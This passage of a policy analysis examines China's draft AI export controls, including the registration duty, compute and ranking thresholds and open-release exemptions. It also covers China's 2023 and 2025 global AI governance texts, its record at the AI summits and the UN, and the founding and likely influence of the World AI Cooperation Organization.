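The list does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. According to 荣, this exempts DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that future open releases would qualify for automatic licences, so developers would still have to apply but could expect to export almost immediately afterwards. The ministry promised the same treatment for several other cases, including joint research that uses foreign resources,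 chip manufacturing abroad, work on international standards, and data centres that Chinese companies build and run overseas. Deployment on a company's own cloud abroad may also qualify.

The ministry offered "more convenience and support" for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body founded in Shanghai in July 2026. The exports must serve capacity building, technology sharing or joint rule-making. The ministry did not say whether this meant automatic licences or something more generous. Membership could still help a government that wants to run a leading Chinese model on its own servers.

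### The part already in force

Only a registration duty has taken effect, although the headline of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, makes the whole list sound final. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register first on the commerce ministry's online system, a requirement that lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The duty also covers exports already under way. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

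Under the Ministry of Commerce's announcement, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other situations by notice. On the form, the company states who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the export is worth.

The rule on foreign control follows a recent case. Manus, a company that had developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China's investment security office blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. 荣 says the case pushed the government towards clearer rules on which AI technology may leave the country.

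Registration is not a licence, and it does not seem to have delayed companies so far. On 22 October, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to state media, reported in its commentary *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day that it had completed registration for some of its models.

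The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Token Runner found no final version on the ministry's pages on 28 October, and on 2 November China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The figures are best read as a proposal, because lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that officials had already adjusted some of the AI criteria since an earlier draft to keep up with the industry.

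### Safety reasons and other reasons

The ministry's main stated reason is safety. It said that some of the technologies, such as AI that writes malicious code, could be used to attack infrastructure, military systems or government networks, and could endanger national security and the common security of humanity if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. It also said that AI must always remain under human control. It called the revision routine, said it did not target any particular country, and pointed out that other major economies control similar exports.

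This reasoning fits the malicious-code item well, but it fits the three tests for large models much less well, because an attacker abroad could misuse a restricted model through an API without anyone needing a licence. It is even harder to reconcile with open release, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and keep a copy permanently. National Technical Committee 260 lists these weaknesses of open models in its framework, yet the commerce ministry would license their release automatically.

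The tests make more sense as a way to track valuable technology and who owns it. Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to advanced models since June, in closed meetings involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft exempts APIs and licenses open releases automatically, which puts it much closer to the lenient end.

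The draft governs transfers abroad and adds no safety duty at home, which is an important limit for frontier safety. A developer that trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and kept it in its own laboratory would have no obligations to the commerce ministry under the draft or to the CAC under the filing rules. To publish the weights, it would have to register and, after the list takes effect, obtain an automatic licence. That would give the state some notice of a powerful model's release. But the registration form covers the buyer, the purpose and the price, and a developer could complete it without having tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

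### Compute in a future AI law

China could introduce a domestic compute threshold in its planned general AI law, which the economic planning agency promised in November to speed up. The country's five-year plan refers to "trigger-based regulation", which could include a compute threshold but could equally describe rules that apply after an accident or once a service reaches a certain number of users.

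Some Chinese scholars have suggested using compute, as in the "critical AI" class of the unofficial 2024 draft law. Others start from the EU's tiers of risk. The law article *Tiered Governance of Artificial Intelligence under the Risk-reduction Principle* recommends a dedicated statute that sorts AI by risk and sets duties in proportion to that risk, with exemptions for companies that test products in a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial). It argues that China has the beginnings of the idea of tiered governance but no detailed rules for applying it.

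The argument for numerical criteria is mainly that they are clear. 玉渊谭天 defends the figures in the export list by arguing that companies can check their models against a number instead of guessing what regulators want. The same argument would apply to a safety law, and it matters quite a lot in China because the test in the filing rules is so vague.

But in the same commentary, 玉渊谭天 also observes that training a top model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, while checking its risks takes far less compute, so research institutes and governments can do the checking too. 玉渊谭天 uses this to reject the idea that only the leading AI companies can judge what is safe. But if testing takes so much less compute, a regulator also has less need to use compute as a stand-in for danger, at least once the model exists.

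US chip controls complicate the choice. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and projects that the gap will reach seventeen times by 2027. Developers short of chips have a strong reason to get more capability out of each operation, as DeepSeek did with V3. If they succeed, a threshold calibrated on American training runs will miss some of China's most capable models. The shortage also makes a threshold of 10^26 easier for Beijing to adopt, since fewer Chinese developers could cross it. For the same reason, the threshold would do little for safety at first.

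The export draft suggests how Chinese officials might deal with this problem. In addition to the compute figure, it includes tests of model size and ranking that a developer short of chips can still meet. Legislators could use all three tests in a domestic safety law, but they would still have to decide what a developer must do once its model meets one of them. The ranking test also could not apply until the model was finished.

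## China's proposals for global AI governance, from the 2023 initiative to WAICO

China has not proposed a compute threshold to other governments. Its draft export list includes a 10^26 figure, but neither of its two main international texts, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, contains a similar one. In both texts, China asks countries to grade AI by risk, work towards common standards and give developing countries more help and a larger say. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose first plans are mostly about helping developing countries.

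### The 2023 initiative

President Xi Jinping announced the initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) shows that China sent the text to the Secretary-General within a week.

The main safety proposal in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is a system for testing and assessing AI "based on AI risk levels", with different management for each tier and category. The ministry does not define the levels, suggest who should do the testing or explain what should happen to a system that fails. It also asks developers to make AI explainable and traceable and to always keep it under human control.

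Under the 2023 initiative's principles on sovereignty, anyone who supplies AI to another country should strictly obey that country's laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's "social systems and social order". These principles fit China's filing regime closely, because a foreign chatbot company that accepted them would have little ground to object to a Chinese security assessment.

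China also opposes "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI, and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain. China does not name any country, but the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China on 17 October 2023, the day the forum opened.

A government could endorse the whole initiative and keep its existing rules, because China seeks broad consensus on governance "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". The most ambitious institutional idea is a body to govern AI, but China supports only discussions about creating one "within the United Nations framework".

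### The 2025 action plan

China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Most of the plan's 13 points concern development, including data centres, industrial uses, energy and public services. Its safety point keeps the idea of tiered management, though now only as something to "explore", and adds information sharing and emergency response.

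Two phrases in the plan could mislead a reader looking for a compute threshold. China calls for a "unified computing power standard system" in a passage on power supply, networks and data centres. Such standards would presumably help computing facilities in different countries work together, and are unrelated to how much computation goes into a model. The word "thresholds" appears once, where China wants to lower the thresholds of innovation and application, meaning to make AI easier to develop and use.

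| Matter | 2023 initiative | 2025 action plan |
|---|---|---|
| Risk grading | Tiers and categories, undefined | The same, to "explore" |
| Testing | An assessment system based on risk levels | A risk testing and evaluation system, and platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments |
| Technical standards | Norms and standards based on broad consensus | Work through the main international standards bodies; common standards for computing infrastructure and for energy and water efficiency |
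| Capacity building | Assistance to developing countries | Joint laboratories, infrastructure, training and shared datasets |
| The UN's role | Talks on an institution to govern AI | "Main channel", with a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue |
| Blocs and barriers | Opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and coercive measures | Reduce and remove technology barriers |
| Compute threshold or other numerical trigger | None | None |

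Technical standards are the clearest case of harmonization in the plan, which names the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission as the bodies to work through. Their standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. China doesn't ask other countries to match its approval process, and neither text sets common penalties or deadlines for reporting incidents.

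Mutual recognition of safety assessments would affect frontier models more directly, and it requires no shared threshold. But the plan lists this proposal under capacity building, alongside joint laboratories and training courses for developing countries. The most likely users are therefore governments that import Chinese models and have few testers of their own, rather than regulators in Brussels or California. If the platforms relied on China's current filing tests, those governments would get no separate check of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

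The plan also supports the free flow of technology resources, but only "non-sensitive" ones, which leaves room for the export controls that China drafted the following year.

### The founding of WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the same conference in July 2025. Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

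Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aim, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July.

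SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 WAICO members, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kenya, Iran and Vietnam. SESEC counts only Belarus, Serbia and Georgia as European. A Chinese research centre cited by SESEC estimates that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's land and population.

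India's World found no Western or strongly Western-aligned country among WAICO's members and expected none to join. India also stayed out, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. The United States, every EU state and South Korea are not members either, so no WAICO member has adopted or announced a compute threshold for safety duties.

A Council of members makes WAICO's decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC's account of the agreement mentions no power to write binding rules, inspect developers or penalize members. It is still unclear how the Council votes and who funds WAICO. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), by Veronika Blablová of the Slovak think tank CEIAS, said that little was known about how WAICO would function or where its money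 would come from.

SESEC lists three priorities: capacity building, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. Drafting guidelines, the first job that Ma had announced, is not among them. However, RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, puts "harmonizing technical standards" first among WAICO's functions. Its reading deserves some weight because six of that body's members had joined WAICO. But technical standards that let systems work together are very different from shared duties for frontier developers.

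China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, and Xinhua published the decision the same day. According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, China was the first member to ratify, and WAICO had 38 members by then but was still preparing for full operation.

Most of the early activity has been Chinese promises. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), in July Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. If all the training places went to WAICO's other 36 members at the time, each would get about 28 a year. That could help a small ministry considerably, but it would not give many countries the staff to test frontier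 models.

China's economic planning agency and other departments also issued an international cooperation plan in July, covering eight areas. These include data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The October draft export list offered easier terms for some transfers between WAICO members.

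### Why Beijing prefers the UN

Each of the 193 countries in the UN General Assembly has one vote, and developing countries are a large majority. Their main caucus, the Group of 77, has more than 130 members and often speaks jointly with China. When the Assembly created its two AI bodies in August 2025, Iraq's representative spoke for "the Group of 77 and China". According to Xinhua, the representative called for developing countries to take a full part in shaping AI governance, on principles of sovereignty, fairness and transparency.

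China has much less influence in groups of rich countries such as the G7 and the OECD. It belongs to neither, and both have written AI principles that other governments then had to decide whether to follow. SESEC describes WAICO as oriented towards developing countries and as a counterpart to the OECD-linked Global Partnership on AI.

China's position serves its own interests, but there is also a fair argument for it. AI will affect countries that had no part in writing the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, and many of them have no developer large enough for a compute threshold to matter. Their more pressing problems are limited access to models and a shortage of trained people, which thresholds do not address.

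China can also support UN governance of AI without much risk that the UN will soon impose limits on Chinese developers. General Assembly resolutions don't bind countries. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but China has a veto there.

In *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment describes a shift in China's AI diplomacy from infrastructure and technical standards towards remaking global norms and institutions. India's World quotes his view that Washington's retreat from these negotiations gives Beijing a chance to show leadership and win support in the Global South for a state-centred approach.

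### China's record at the summits and the UN

China has also pursued AI diplomacy outside the UN. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States and the EU, at a summit convened by Britain. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

Six months later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. These would be based on capabilities rather than compute, and would mark the point at which a model posed severe risks without adequate safeguards. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed separate company commitments, which included setting risk thresholds for its own models.

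In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain declined to sign. Both China and the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later.

Seoul is the one summit in this record where China did not sign, and it was also where ministers came closest to agreeing on common limits. One missing signature is weak evidence that China rejects shared risk thresholds. The summit opened with a leaders' session for the G7 and a few partners, and China may have objected to the setting more than to the content. TC260 has since called for shared international norms on catastrophic AI risks.

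At the UN, China's work on AI has mostly focused on international development. It drafted the General Assembly's July 2024 resolution on AI capacity building, which passed without a vote and had more than 140 co-sponsors. In March 2024, it co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI.

China then backed the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which the UN General Assembly set up in Resolution 79/325, though they were not a Chinese project. The Assembly had already decided to create a scientific panel in the Pact for the Future in September 2024, and Denmark welcomed both bodies on the EU's behalf. The panel's 40 experts assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and report each year to the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss policy, first in Geneva in 2026 and then in New York in 2027. Neither body can place duties on developers.

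At a UN AI dialogue in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. China's argument was thus more about access to AI than about how strictly to regulate it.

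China has also discussed AI directly with the United States. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 TNW reported preparations for the first official AI talks under President Trump, and in September the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. These talks exclude the developing countries that China wants to include elsewhere. Excluding them is defensible for emergencies, since China and the United States have most of the leading developers and would need to reach each other quickly. China therefore treats the UN as the main place to discuss general principles, but not the only place to discuss danger.

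### Influence and duplication

WAICO is hard to reconcile with China's preference for the UN. In 2023 China supported talks inside the UN about an institution to govern AI, but three years later it opened one outside the UN system, with its headquarters in China.

Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, one of the experts CEIAS consulted, sees WAICO as part of a strategy to build parallel institutions led by Beijing. He argues that it can be effective without replacing existing forums. If it trains officials, sets technical standards and builds lasting networks, China's approach to AI may come to seem normal, and members can then promote it in other forums. He particularly objects to the emphasis on sovereignty, which in his view shields state control of information from human rights law.

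To Blablová, WAICO seems to be mostly a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries, and she thinks it may be a mistake to treat it mainly as a rule-making body. She expects it to give Beijing a standing group of supporters at the UN and more openings for Chinese AI, and she expects standards to spread through the infrastructure and models that countries adopt. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, likewise describes open models as a way for China to become the global default, but she doubts that its companies can make much money from giving them away.

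China says developing countries asked for the plan. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, presented it in June as a response to the Global South's call to close the gap in access to AI, and Xi repeated the point in July. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

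Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. His presence makes it harder to argue that WAICO is hostile to the UN. But in the remarks Xinhua reported, he supported wide participation and did not settle how the UN and WAICO should divide the work.

The case that WAICO duplicates the UN is fairly weak so far. Training courses and weather warnings may overlap with the work of UN development agencies, but they don't compete with the scientific panel, and WAICO has not yet published any rules that conflict with a UN text. The case that it extends Chinese influence is much stronger, because China proposed it, hosts it, ratified first and made the main early offers of help.

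This kind of influence can still benefit the members. Asia Times argues that countries used to following AI rules written by others should accept an invitation to help write them, even if Beijing's interests shaped the invitation, and then judge WAICO on what it delivers. Whether members actually help write the rules depends heavily on how the Council votes.

Blablová also suggests that WAICO could improve safety by encouraging stricter testing as leading Chinese models spread. She cites studies finding that the safeguards of some of these models are easier to bypass through prompting than those of comparable Western models. Xi's July pledges did not include model testing.
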